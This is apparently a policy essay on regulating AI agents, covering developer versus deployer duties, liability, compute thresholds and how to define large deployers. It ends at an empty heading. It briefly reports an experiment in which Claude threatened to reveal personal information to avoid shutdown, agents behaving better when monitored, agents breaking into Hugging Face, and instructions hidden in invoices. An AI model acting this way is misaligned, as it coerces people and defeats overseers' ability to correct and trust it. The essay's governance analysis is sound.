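Banks take their supervisors' questions seriously because they cannot operate without a licence. A retailer doesn't need a licence to pay its suppliers, whether or not it uses an AI agent. Licences seem useful but not essential for making firms obey. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT, although OpenAI had no licence for it to revoke, and the Digital Services Act relies on fines.

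The information that bank supervisors collect would be harder to replace. They receive regular confidential reports and can talk to a bank's staff before anything goes wrong, while a retailer's regulator might hear about an agent only after a supplier complained. Resident examiners would be very expensive outside finance. JPMorgan alone had dozens of them in 2012, and they missed the spreadsheet. If 100 officials, the number in Germany's draft AI law, supervised 300 large deployers, each official would have three firms to watch.

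Even in banking, close supervision depends on political support. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks. If supervisors with long-established powers face such limits, a new authority overseeing retailers and manufacturers could face at least as much resistance.

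The case for close supervision is also weaker in most other industries than in banking. Governments insure bank deposits and may have to rescue a failing bank, so the public has a direct stake in how banks manage risk. If the retailer's agent pays the wrong people, most of the loss falls on the retailer and its suppliers. A hospital or power company would be a better candidate for bank-like supervision than a retailer with the same number of agents.

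Several banking requirements could work without a licence or a resident supervisor. Any large firm could keep an inventory of its agents, have independent staff test them, make a senior manager responsible for them and demand more from its suppliers. The FCA requires financial firms to ensure that companies doing outsourced work for them disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and give access to data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that technology suppliers responded by offering special contract terms for financial customers. Suppliers might refuse a single retailer that asked for the same access, but they would have a strong reason to agree if the law required every large deployer to ask for it.

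An authority short of staff could rely partly on independent audits, as the Digital Services Act does. The auditor would need access to the agents' logs and payment records, since a review of written policies would not have found the fault in JPMorgan's spreadsheet. Because the firm would be paying, the auditor might hesitate to upset a valuable client. The authority could reduce that pressure by choosing the auditor itself or repeating a few audits each year with its own staff.

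## Should the duties fall on developers, deployers or both?

Financial regulators used to supervise banks and mostly leave their technology suppliers alone, but some now also oversee the most important suppliers. American AI law is instead starting with the suppliers, the large AI developers, while the EU divides duties between developers and deployers. New duties for large deployers would make sense only if those firms can prevent harm that developers can't, or can prevent harm more cheaply than developers can.

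### The case for regulating developers

An authority would have far fewer developers than deployers to supervise. About 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, while only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Caputo (2025) describes two further advantages of regulating developers. It places the burden on businesses that can afford it rather than on users. And because training a leading model has taken enormous computing power, officials could track who was building one and roughly predict its capabilities.

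Developers can also correct faults that deployers can only work around. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude a goal and access to a simulated company's emails. Claude learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. A deployer could take away such an agent's access to email but could not remove its tendency to make threats, and other customers using the same model might have the same problem. A deployer's tests might not reveal this tendency, since research suggests that agents can behave better when they expect monitoring.

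Some dangers arise before a model has any customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so no outside deployer could have stopped them. Even the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks that the risks from the most advanced models are real and that existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate them.

Scholars, campaigners and developers have proposed putting duties on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers as companies, rather than particular models or uses. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation, according to the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that OpenAI published its blueprint on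 2 June 2026, one day after a White House executive order on advanced AI. A proposal in Lawfare would create a self-regulatory body whose rules bind every developer of frontier models, with a right of appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts.

The companies' support is weak evidence that such rules would work. A developer may support them because it prefers one federal law to a different law in each state, or because it already meets them. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. Stricter rules for developers could address that objection, so it is not in itself a reason to regulate deployers.

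### The case for regulating deployers

A developer can't write a payment rule that suits every customer. The retailer's supplier-records team may need an agent that can change bank details, but giving the same permission to the agent that pays invoices would be dangerous. The retailer knows which agent does which job, and it can withdraw a permission in minutes without waiting for anyone to retrain a model.

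Duties on deployers also work when the developer is out of reach. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. If the retailer runs one of these on its own computers, the developer can't see what the agent does or switch it off, and may be in a country where the authority has no power. The authority can still inspect the retailer.

Nadella's argument that companies should keep authority over the models they use supports this position, although he was advising companies, not proposing a law. Reed and colleagues find that most existing regulation already places duties on the firm that uses AI, and that regulators have to treat this firm as primarily responsible because it controls the setting in which the AI acts.

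Developers could leave deployers with problems that deployers can't solve. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software companies in the United States have sometimes shifted the job of managing risks onto their users. That works badly when the users have little practical control. Requiring the retailer to monitor its invoice agent would achieve little if the supplier didn't provide usable logs.

### Dividing the work

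Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to how much each party contributed to a risk and what it knew, controlled and could have prevented. The firm using the AI would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded their research, but their proposal would give more duties to companies like Microsoft that supply AI to others. The researchers also suggest that regulators could require the major AI companies to look for dangers across a whole industry, since few people elsewhere have the expertise. This would help an understaffed authority but rely on developers to report problems with their own products.

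When several organisations share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". If a law required both parties to monitor the invoice agent, the developer might assume the retailer was checking payments, while the retailer assumed the developer was watching for strange behaviour. A law that divides responsibility therefore has to give each party specific tasks.

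Developers and deployers are also harder to tell apart when a customer changes the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines firms that modify someone else's model, for example by training it further on their own data (fine-tuning) or by adding software that extends what it can do (scaffolding). A retailer that built its own invoice agent could be a downstream developer in this sense, but one that used a model as supplied would not. Modifications can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident.

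Regulators could place duties directly on these firms. This would let officials intervene when a modification was dangerous, but they would also have to supervise a large and varied group of companies. Some of these companies would know too little about the original model to judge the risk.

Alternatively, regulators could require the original developer to screen customers, monitor their changes to the model and cut off anyone who removed a safeguard. Officials would have fewer companies to supervise, but developers might forbid useful changes or watch their customers too closely. Many of these controls would also be impractical for models that anyone can download. A third approach, relying on voluntary guidance and existing liability law, would be the lightest but may give firms too little reason to prevent harm.

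Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and duties on the original developers, and add duties for downstream developers if the risks remained too high. In their sketch, a firm would have to register and show that its changes were safe if it had knowingly weakened a regulated model's safeguards, or had other reasons to think its changes could create an unacceptable risk. A security company that fine-tuned a model to break into computer systems might have to do this. The retailer with the invoice agent probably wouldn't, because Williams and colleagues focus mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

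Much of the disagreement over whether duties should fall on developers or deployers comes from people having different harms in mind. Someone worried about a model that helps a terrorist will naturally start with the company that trained it. Someone worried about wrongly rejected job applicants or unpaid suppliers has more reason to start with the employer or retailer that deployed the agent.

### Who can fix a failure most cheaply?

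One way to assign a duty is to give it to whoever could prevent a particular failure at the lowest total cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flaw in a model makes agents at 1,000 companies obey instructions hidden in invoices. The developer could correct the flaw for $10 million. If each deployer instead built its own protection for $50,000, together they would spend $50 million, so the developer should fix it.

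Suppose that 20 companies have let their invoice agents change suppliers' bank details, which the agents don't need to do. Correcting the permissions costs each company $50,000, or $1 million in total. The agents' developer can't correct them because it doesn't control the companies' systems, so the companies, as deployers, have to do it.

The answer can also depend on how many companies a flaw affects. With these figures, fixing a flaw in the model is cheaper only if it affects more than 200 deployers ($10 million ÷ $50,000). If the flaw appeared only with an unusual type of invoice that 30 companies used, it would make sense for those companies to protect themselves, for $1.5 million in total, even though the fault lay in the model.

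In the first example, a legal duty on the developer would avoid the need for 1,000 companies to negotiate separately. Without it, each company could pay the developer $10,000 to correct the flaw and save $40,000, but each would prefer to let the others pay, and many would not know that the flaw existed. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, doubts that private bargaining can be relied on with AI, partly because its behaviour is so hard to predict.

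Deployers may still have to act first. If the correction took three months, each company could meanwhile spend $2,000 to have a clerk approve unusual invoices. This measure and the correction would together cost $12 million, far less than $50 million. Deployers should therefore have a duty to limit the damage even when the developer has to remove the cause.

This test assumes that both solutions work equally well. If the deployers' protections stopped only half of the attacks, the case for correcting the model would be even stronger. The test also requires someone to know what went wrong, and at first the retailer may know only that its money has gone to the wrong account. Both parties therefore need to keep records and share them before anyone has established who was at fault.

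The right party to bear a duty therefore depends on the kind of failure:

| Failure | Who should fix it | What the other party should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes threats to reach its goal | Developer | Deployers restrict the agent and report what happened |
| The agent has a permission it doesn't need | Deployer | The developer or intermediary explains what each permission allows |
| A model update makes a previously safe setup dangerous | Both | The developer gives notice of the update, and the deployer tests its agent again |

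The third kind is the hardest to regulate because each party may have acted reasonably on its own. Large deployers can help here, since a company with thousands of agents can afford to test every update, and smaller customers could learn of problems from its results if it had to share them.

### Who pays for the harm?

Liability law divides the burden by deciding who must compensate a victim, which also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. Kolt looks to agency law, the rules on when one person is liable for what another does on their behalf. If a simple version of these rules made a company liable only for AI agents under its close control, the company could escape liability by not controlling them.

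Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. If the retailer's agent pays €400,000 to a fake supplier, the retailer could have required a phone call before the payment, and it can afford the loss. A small software company that sold the retailer the agent might not be able to do either.

Kolt also draws on an American rule that makes an employer or other principal liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. A similar rule for AI could make the retailer liable if it gave an untested agent access to its bank account. The traditional rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether this limit suits software that behaves unpredictably.

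Herbosch uses economic reasoning to divide liability between developers and deployers. Developers would generally face strict liability, which means they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. This would encourage them to improve their agents and warn customers about weaknesses. Exceptions would include cases where a deployer had freely and knowingly accepted the risk. Deployers would be liable only if they were negligent, meaning they had failed to take reasonable care.

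One legal test treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a phone call to a supplier costs the retailer €20, and one unusual invoice in 10,000 is a forgery that would cost €400,000. The expected loss per invoice is €400,000 ÷ 10,000, or €40, so the retailer should make the call. If only one such invoice in 50,000 were forged, the expected loss would be €8, and the retailer could reasonably skip the call.

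Herbosch would expect more care from deployers that know more about their agents. A doctor who understood the limits of a simple diagnostic tool would face something close to strict liability for relying on it wrongly, while the owner of a complicated self-driving car would face a lower standard. Under the same principle, a bank with its own AI engineers would usually owe more care than a corner shop, and the law would not need to define a large deployer. But the principle could discourage companies from learning about their agents. Courts could reduce this problem by judging each firm on what a firm of its kind ought to have known.

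Current law leaves gaps in this arrangement. Herbosch explains that American product liability does not cover purely economic losses, so the packaging supplier could not use it to recover an unpaid invoice. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular decision by the developer or deployer caused the harm. The EU once proposed shifting the burden of proof in some AI cases, and Herbosch thinks this would give companies a reason to keep thorough logs.

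One company's carelessness should not automatically excuse the other. Tesla used a driver's negligence as a defence after an accident involving one of its semi-autonomous cars. Herbosch warns that if this defence succeeded too easily, developers would have a reason to design products that make the deployer look careless instead of designing safer ones.

Contracts can shift the cost again. Williams and colleagues note that a contract may include an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's liability. Either party can make this promise, and suppliers often limit how much they will pay. If the retailer's software supplier capped its liability at one year's fees of €60,000, the retailer would bear €340,000 of the €400,000 loss even if the supplier was entirely to blame. Such a contract would not normally stop the packaging firm from suing either company, because the packaging firm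 never agreed to it.

Liability is least useful when each victim loses little. If a retailer's AI agent underpays a supplier by €40, the supplier is unlikely to sue, even if the agent has underpaid 2,000 others. An authority with access to the retailer's payment records could deal with all the underpayments at once.

### When the developer is also the deployer

A developer that uses its own agents is also their deployer. OpenAI's researchers run thousands of agents on mathematical problems, and in five of the six incidents from 2026 described earlier, the developer was running the agents. A developer may also use a model internally before releasing it, so a rule that applied only from release would start too late to cover that use.

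The duties suggested for large deployers would suit developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic well. They could keep an inventory of their internal agents, limit the agents' permissions and name someone who can stop them. They should find this easier than a retailer would, because they can change the model and read all its logs. But a law that identified large deployers by what they pay for AI might not cover these developers, since they don't buy their own models.

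Internal use also removes an outside check. The retailer can compare an agent's payments with its deliveries and complain to the developer when they don't match. If Anthropic's agent makes a mistake in Anthropic's research, customers may never see it. Anthropic also has a strong commercial reason to keep the agent running, particularly if it helps to build the next model.

Outside reviewers can partly replace this check. For *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the testing organisation METR, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its internal review and answered more than two dozen questions about its risk report. The report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including monitoring for signs that Anthropic's own progress was speeding up and tests of how well its AI could do research. An outside body can therefore examine some of a developer's internal use without making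 all the evidence public. But Anthropic cooperated, and an authority would need the power to obtain similar evidence from a company that refused.

### Rules that depend on training compute

A law on developers has to specify which developers it covers, and lawmakers have often done this by setting a threshold for the computation used to train a model. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. Such a threshold works well only if the amount of training computation is a good guide to what a model can do.

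A developer that matched the leading models with less computation could stay below California's threshold and so not be covered by its law. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, so it may cover many models that California's law does not.

Caputo predicted this problem in early 2025. Compute was a useful trigger while developers improved models mainly by enlarging the first stage of training. As developers find other ways to improve models, the size of that stage becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

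The total also depends on what a developer must count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that some proposed counting rules would let developers leave out large parts of their work, such as abandoned training attempts. When a developer uses the output of one model (the "teacher") to train another, the paper supports counting the teacher as well. Suppose a developer spent 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a teacher and 3 × 10²⁵ on the model it released. The two together would exceed California's threshold, although the released model alone would be well below it.

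Lawmakers could lower the threshold, but they would then cover more small developers and might soon have to lower it again. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach avoids much of the problem by regulating the company. A law could cover any developer that spends more than a certain amount on AI research each year, whatever it spends on a particular model. It could also cover the developer's use of its own agents. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that laws limited to large developers may miss highly capable agents from smaller ones.

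The weakness of compute thresholds is a reason to choose a better trigger, but it doesn't undermine the case for regulating developers. It also adds something to the case for regulating deployers, because the retailer's agent can send the same €400,000 to the wrong account whether its model took 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations to train.

### Can large customers make demands of developers?

Large customers might be able to impose some of these duties without a law. If 1% of customers provide 80% of the leading developers' business revenue, those customers could in principle refuse to buy unless a developer accepted audits, supplied full logs and promptly reported incidents to them.

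However, a group of customers can provide most of a company's revenue while each has very little power over it. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers paid an average of about $2.2 million, and its total revenue was roughly $35 billion. Losing one such customer would cost Anthropic about 0.006% of its revenue. About 1,600 would have to leave together to cost it 10%, and competing businesses would find that hard to organise and might break competition law by trying.

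A few customers are much more important to a developer than the rest. Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for close to a quarter of Anthropic's revenue at one point in 2025, so either could have pressed for better terms. But both are intermediaries, and the companies that use their products may not benefit from the terms they negotiate for themselves. Customers also have less bargaining power when they can't easily switch to another developer, for example because they have built hundreds of agents around one model.

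They may not use that power to protect anyone else. The retailer would gain from better logs because they would help it recover its own money, but it has less reason to pay for an audit that mainly protects its suppliers or the public. A customer might also agree to keep incident reports confidential, and so learn about a dangerous fault while smaller companies continued to use the same model.

Customers can more realistically demand logs of their own agents than audits of the model. Logs are relatively easy to provide, and customers have an obvious claim to them. Audits are harder because developers want to protect trade secrets, and thousands of customers could not sensibly each send their own inspectors. They could instead accept the findings of one independent auditor.

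The best evidence that customers can obtain such terms comes from British finance, where the law requires firms to secure cooperation and access from the companies they outsource work to. Reed and colleagues expect AI suppliers to resist making similar promises about agents, because the main risk is behaviour that the suppliers can't predict either. Commercial contracts are usually confidential, so it is hard to tell how often large customers have obtained such terms without a legal requirement. According to published accounts, none of the six incidents from 2026 came to light because a customer had a contractual right to know, though most of them did not involve a customer's agents.

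Public authorities could strengthen customers' position without dictating every contract. Reed and colleagues suggest official guidance on what information firms should obtain from their suppliers. Suppliers would not have to provide it but would find it harder to refuse. The EU's AI Office can also publish voluntary model terms for some contracts between companies in the supply chain, although Gardhouse and colleagues doubt these terms alone will get the necessary information to everyone who needs it. A corner shop would benefit from a large retailer's bargaining only if the developer then offered the same terms to all its customers.

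## Which firms should a rule for large deployers cover, and what would it miss?

Lawmakers who want to place duties on large deployers have to define "large". They could use revenue, headcount, AI spending, tokens used, the number of agents, or how serious the effects of the agents' actions could be. Which firms are covered depends on the measure, and a firm that ranks low on most of them can still do serious harm.

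### Six ways to define a large deployer

The table applies one cut-off for each measure to four invented firms, with bold type marking the firms each measure would cover. The bank spends on AI at the median rate per employee in Ramp's June data, and the software firm spends at the rate of the top 1%. The intermediary sells customer-service agents to thousands of other businesses. The water operator supplies a small town and uses one agent, which adjusts the chemicals that disinfect the water.

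| Measure and cut-off | Large bank | Software firm | Intermediary | Water operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million | **$20 billion** | $80 million | **$600 million** | $12 million |
| More than 5,000 staff | **60,000** | 200 | 300 | 40 |
| AI spending above $10 million a year | $8.2 million | **$17.9 million** | **$60 million** | $20,000 |
| More than 50 trillion tokens a year | 5 trillion | 20 trillion | **125 trillion** | 10 billion |
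| More than 1,000 agents in its own operations | 300 | **1,500** | 50 | 1 |
| An agent that could do grave, lasting harm | **Yes, it releases large payments** | No, it proposes code for engineers to test | No, it answers customers' questions | **Yes, it sets chemical doses** |

No two rows select the same firms. The cut-offs are arbitrary; a spending threshold of $8 million, for example, would cover the bank. But any size threshold low enough to cover the water operator would also cover a huge number of ordinary small businesses.

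Revenue is the easiest measure to check, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. It also shows roughly who can afford a compliance programme. But it doesn't measure how much a company uses agents, so a mining company that barely uses AI would have the same duties as a bank that relies on it heavily.

Headcount becomes less useful as a threshold as agents take over work. If a firm with 6,000 employees replaced 1,500 of them with agents, it would drop below the 5,000 cut-off just as it began using agents heavily.

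AI spending is closer to what an overseer wants to know, and an authority could check a firm's figure against the developers' sales records. But if the price of tokens halved, the software firm could double its use without spending more, so a fixed limit would gradually stop covering firms whose use was growing. A spending limit could also miss a firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, because it may pay no developer.

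Counting tokens avoids the problem of prices, but a token in a meeting summary counts the same as a token in a payment instruction. Counting tokens also ranks the intermediary far above the other three, even though its clients deploy most of the agents involved. Lawmakers could instead require intermediaries to tell the authority which clients exceed the limit. That would move the duty to the firms that can see the results of the agents' actions.

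If a rule covered firms based on how many agents they use, firms could change their totals by counting or grouping agents differently. Twelve copies of an invoice agent made from one template could count as one agent or twelve, and a firm with 1,200 narrow agents could merge them into 900 broader ones, which might well be more dangerous. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish the quantity of agents from their quality, which includes speed, reliability and the tools they can use. They also expect the two to compound, so a thousand fast, capable agents with access to valuable data would give a firm far more power than a thousand slow ones.

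The gravity of the potential harm comes closest to what an authority should care about. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, the United States and New Zealand have warned about agents that have excessively broad access to external systems, data and tools, and about actions that happen faster than people can review them. Neither danger depends on the firm's size.

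A gravity test could list the powers that matter, such as releasing large payments, controlling physical equipment or changing who has access to a system. Lawmakers could narrow it to actions that are hard to reverse or affect many people. The EU AI Act's high-risk list already works a little like this. It includes safety components in the water supply, but not the power to move money.

An authority can't see an agent's permissions from outside, so each firm would have to classify its own agents, and some would describe a powerful agent as a minor one. Permissions also change quickly. A water operator's agent might only recommend doses one day and set them itself the next. Regulators that already supervise particular industries could help, because they know which firms run the water supply, for example, even if they don't yet know which of those firms use agents to run it.

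Combining the measures seems better than choosing one, but which firms the rule covers depends on how lawmakers combine them. A rule for firms that were large by revenue *and* had a grave agent would cover only the bank. A rule for firms that met any of the six tests would cover all four, which would be reasonable only if their duties differed. Lawmakers could require large firms to keep an inventory and tell the authority about their most powerful agents. They could require any firm with a grave agent, whatever its size, to limit that agent, be able to stop it and report its failures. The water operator would then have duties for only one agent and would not need a compliance department.

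### A company with two employees

Medvi, an American company that sells weight-loss drugs online, shows why headcount is a poor measure. It sold $401 million worth of products in 2025, its first full year, according to a *New York Times* profile reprinted in The Star as *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026). The Times checked the revenue and profit against the company's financial records. Medvi became known as a $1.8 billion company with two employees, but the $1.8 billion is what it was on track to sell in 2026, and it has no official valuation.

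Medvi's two employees are its founder, Matthew Gallagher, and his brother. The company also pays two contract engineers, media agencies, a law firm and an accounting firm. Two telehealth platforms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Medvi has sales of about $200 million per employee, while its rival Hims, with a staff of 2,442, had about $1 million. The two figures are hard to compare because much of the difference comes from work that other companies' employees do for Medvi.

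Even so, no plausible headcount limit would cover Medvi. The $500 million revenue limit in the table would not have covered it in 2025 either, and if the authority used the previous year's accounts, Medvi would have been exempt throughout 2026. A spending limit might also have missed it. Gallagher launched the company with $20,000, which paid for both the software and the first month of marketing. Software later cost Medvi less than marketing or the platforms' fees.

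Medvi had problems with its AI systems from the start. The Star describes a customer-service chatbot that sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured, and told customers that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it did not. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports a more serious complaint, a warning letter that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent the company in February 2026 over claims that falsely implied the FDA had approved its drugs. Medvi responded that the website making the claims belonged to an affiliate marketing agency and that the company had never received a letter from the FDA. Buntz notes that the letter carries Medvi's name and a Medvi email address.

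Buntz also found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many under the names of doctors who appeared to be AI-generated. Gallagher told *Business Insider* that affiliates produced "maybe 30%" of the advertising, and that the company's policy was to disclose AI portrayals of doctors or not use them.

These are mainly complaints about marketing. Neither account shows that an agent chose the claims or placed the advertisements without a person's involvement, so the case is weak evidence about the dangers of agents. It is much stronger evidence that headcount can understate a firm's reach, because Medvi, with two employees, had 250,000 customers by the end of 2025. The FDA could act without any threshold for size or AI use because its authority comes from what Medvi sells.

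An overseer might learn more from the platforms behind Medvi than from Medvi itself. A lawsuit describes Medvi as one of dozens of online shops in OpenLoop's network. Buntz reports that in January 2026 an attacker broke into OpenLoop's systems and claimed to have taken the records of about 1.6 million patients. Buntz does not suggest that an AI agent caused the breach, but an agent with access to the same records could harm the customers of many small companies at once.

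### Does risk follow use?

A threshold based on spending or tokens makes sense only if risk follows use. One way to test this is to break down the harm that a firm can expect from its agents:

expected harm = number of actions × share that go wrong × share of errors that nobody catches in time × average cost of an uncaught error

The amount of use determines only the first of these terms. With invented figures for two of the firms in the earlier table, the others matter more:

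| | Software firm | Water operator |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a year | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Share that go wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Errors that nobody catches in time | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Average cost of an uncaught error | $500 | $5 million |
| Expected harm a year | $50,000 | $500,000 |

The water operator's agent takes a thousandth as many actions as the software firm's and makes errors a tenth as often, but its expected harm is ten times as great. The water operator would also look safer in most years, because it would have one uncaught error every ten years while the software firm would have about 100 a year. An authority that judged firms by last year's incidents would probably send its inspectors to the software firm, where the expected harm is lower.

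Real differences may run in the same direction. Most of the AI spending that Ramp can trace to a department goes to engineering teams, whose errors are comparatively easy to catch. Other work is harder to check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that a qualified practitioner has to assess legal output, and that in long-term planning an early error can compound through every later step.

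Heavy coding use can still cause harm. If the software firm makes control systems for water companies, a fault that gets past its tests could reach all of them. Coding agents may also hold passwords for systems that customers are using. The most alarming incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, mostly involved agents run by AI developers, which must be among the heaviest users of agents. This is some evidence that risk increases with use, although several of those agents were taking tests of their hacking ability, which few other firms would run.

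The premise is sounder when firms use agents for similar work. If two banks give the same agent the same power to release payments, and one bank's agent handles ten times as many payments, that bank will probably have about ten times as many errors. Ranking firms by volume therefore works reasonably well among banks but poorly between a bank and a water company.

These arguments rest on examples, because nobody appears to have published data linking how much firms use agents to how much harm the agents cause. Until someone collects such data for each type of work, a threshold based on use alone is a guess about where the harm occurs.

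### Harm from outside the largest firms

Criminals are the clearest example of agent users that a rule for large deployers would miss. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen attacks that use AI rise sharply since September. The attackers rely on "agentic offensive frameworks", software originally meant for authorised tests of an organisation's defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission in October.

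These attacks are cheap, and the NCSC links them to capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. A criminal gang will not register its agents with an authority, and it may be a small user by any measure. Developers can try to find the resellers and cut off their access, but nobody can recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

A rule for large deployers could still make the firms it covers harder to attack. According to Martin, the NCSC thinks that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen, and that the attacks are easy to detect for now because they are noisy. It also warns that an attacker using AI can find a forgotten access key in minutes. A company with thousands of agents has thousands of accounts to track, and an attacker could find the key of an agent that nobody uses any more. An accurate inventory would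 let the company find that key and cancel it.

Smaller organisations would get no such help from the rule. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and in *Cyber chief* it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed. A small water operator is a plausible victim, and attackers could do more damage if they took over an agent that controlled its chemicals. The operator needs protection from other people's agents as well as supervision of its own.

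The many small firms and individuals who use agents lawfully could also cause a large share of the harm. If a rule covered the firms responsible for 80% of agent use, and the remaining users caused four times as much harm per unit of use, those users would account for half of the total harm. Nobody knows whether the real ratio is close to four, but a ten-person company is less likely than a large firm to have a security team, a tester or anyone who reads the logs.

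An authority could not realistically inspect all these users, but intermediaries could protect many of them through default settings. For example, they could sell accounting agents with a low payment limit that applies unless the customer chooses to raise it. The authority could check the defaults of a few dozen products far more easily than the practices of a million customers.

A large firm's agent may also harm individuals while working exactly as the firm intended. Sharp and colleagues cite studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent could consistently exploit a less capable consumer agent in negotiations. If a retailer's sales agent got an extra €30 out of each shopper this way, it would be acting within its permissions and its logs would show no fault. Rules about permissions and shutdown would not help the shopper, who would have to rely on consumer protection law.

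#### Failures between organisations

Some failures extend beyond any one firm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, describes two settings in which no single organisation can stop every agent. In a shared marketplace, several organisations agree on rules, but each can control only its own agents, and the organisations' incentives may conflict. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and failures can spread through a whole population of them.

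Suppose the purchasing agents of 500 retailers receive news of a shortage of cardboard boxes. Each agent orders an extra month's supply, which is within its limit. The orders empty the warehouses, so the agents see a worse shortage and order again. The packaging firms' customers would be left without boxes, even though every retailer could inspect its own logs and find a series of sensible purchases.

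Large deployers could reduce this danger if they placed most of the orders, since each could limit how fast its agent increased purchases. But a retailer that held back while its competitors kept ordering might be the one that ran out of stock. The operator of the marketplace would be better placed to act, because it sees all the orders and could cap the increase for everyone. If the agents dealt with each other directly over the internet, there might be no such operator.

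The framework identifies who could act on each risk it describes, and for some risks, no existing organisation could. It covers only a selection of risks and does not measure how often they occur, so it is hard to say how much harm the unassigned risks would cause. Even if every large firm complied fully, that would not show that the agents were safe when they interact.

### Side effects, and what lawmakers could do about them

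#### Work moves to small contractors

The retailer could hand its invoices to a 30-person contractor too small for the rule to cover. The contractor's agents would make the same payments with the retailer's money, but nobody would have to keep an inventory of those agents.

Lawmakers could close most of this gap by keeping the retailer responsible for any agent that acts on its systems or spends its money, whoever runs the agent. Its contractors' agents would also count towards its threshold. Financial regulation already takes this approach to outsourcing. The retailer would not have to answer for agents that its law firm used for research, because it receives only the finished advice. Lawmakers could also apply the threshold to the whole corporate group, so that a company could not avoid it by splitting into small subsidiaries.

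Some cases would remain difficult, such as when a contractor uses a subcontractor the retailer has never heard of, or when a marketing affiliate is neither fully independent nor clearly part of the company. Medvi's dispute with the FDA over who ran a website shows how quickly responsibility becomes unclear. The law also should not discourage outsourcing itself, since a specialist contractor might handle agents more safely than the retailer would.

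#### Compliance costs protect incumbents or slow adoption

Suppose an inventory, a monitoring system and a yearly audit together cost $2 million. That is 0.01% of the bank's revenue in the earlier table and 2.5% of the software firm's. Paying it would barely affect the bank, but the software firm might have to cut its research.

The choice of threshold affects competition between established companies and start-ups. A revenue threshold would place the cost mostly on established companies and spare new ones. A threshold based on AI spending would cover fast-growing start-ups while exempting large, established competitors that spend little on AI. Sharp and colleagues think agents could strengthen dominant firms, which have more data and can run more agents, or help start-ups do work that used to need a large staff. A badly chosen threshold could make it more likely that agents strengthen dominant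 firms.

Any single cut-off also gives firms a reason to stay just below it. Duties that increase in steps would reduce this incentive but make the rule more complicated. Large firms may pass compliance work on to their suppliers by sending each one a long questionnaire about its agents, so small businesses could face a lot of paperwork even if the rule exempts them. A standard set of questions would reduce that paperwork.

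Delay also costs money. If an agent would save the retailer $3 million a year, a compulsory review that delayed it by six months would cost the retailer $1.5 million. If the review removed a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million loss, it would save only $500,000 on average. The same delay would be easy to justify for an agent with a one-in-ten chance of poisoning a town's water. This is a good argument for reserving the strictest checks for agents that could do the most serious harm, and for letting firms start low-risk agents without permission.

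#### The regulator grows too close to the firms

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the firms it supervises. An authority for large deployers would be vulnerable because it would depend on those firms for information and probably for experienced staff. The firms could also afford to attend every consultation and argue for standards that matched the systems they already had.

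The risk is probably smaller than for an authority that supervised only a handful of developers. Three hundred large deployers from different industries would find it harder to agree. A retailer may want stricter duties on software suppliers, while a software company that is itself a large deployer may want looser ones. But they would all have an interest in weak inspections.

An authority could publish the reasons for its decisions and make its officials wait before joining firms they supervised. It could also give suppliers, workers and customers a formal part in setting the rules, since they bear much of the harm. The authority would need its own technical staff, because none of these measures would work well if it had to ask the firms to explain their own logs.

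#### Many firms fail on the same day

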